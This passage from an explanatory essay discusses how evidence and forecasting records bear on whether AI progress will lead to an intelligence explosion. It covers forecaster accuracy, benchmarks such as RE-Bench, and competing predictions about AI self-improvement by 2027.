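| Slow progress | 60% | 20% | 25% |

The evidence nearly doubles the probability of an explosion, because it counts heavily against slow progress. But rapid progress without an explosion is still three times as likely as an explosion, because the evidence fits both equally well. Proponents can fairly use AI's record against sceptics who expected progress to stall. It is much weaker evidence against Naam, who expects rapid progress but thinks research will get harder too quickly for an explosion to occur.

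Actual forecasters show a similar pattern. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-range risks. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. Epoch AI suggests that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean, as Lifland and Erdil do. RE-Bench, for instance, tests AI on tidy research problems with quick feedback, whereas a researcher at an AI company may have to work with millions of lines of code.

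Extending trends is a particularly poor guide here, even though it did well in the tournament, because an intelligence explosion would break from the existing trend. Until the break came, people who always assumed that trends would continue could have much better records than people who always predicted a break.

*Second Thoughts* argues that the two main views make much the same predictions until AI can do virtually everything people can. Lifland disagreed and expected plenty of earlier evidence, but he worried that people would ignore it because it would need careful interpretation. Questions about research itself seem more promising than further benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute designed a set of questions to get forecasts of how AI might speed up its own development, and describes them in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

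Sceptics can also make predictions of this kind. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a critic of *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. METR's assessment already makes this look doubtful, but the critic could reply that people still direct the research. To settle this, the two sides would first have to agree on how much of the work AI must do, and how much progress must speed up, for self-improvement to count as meaningful.
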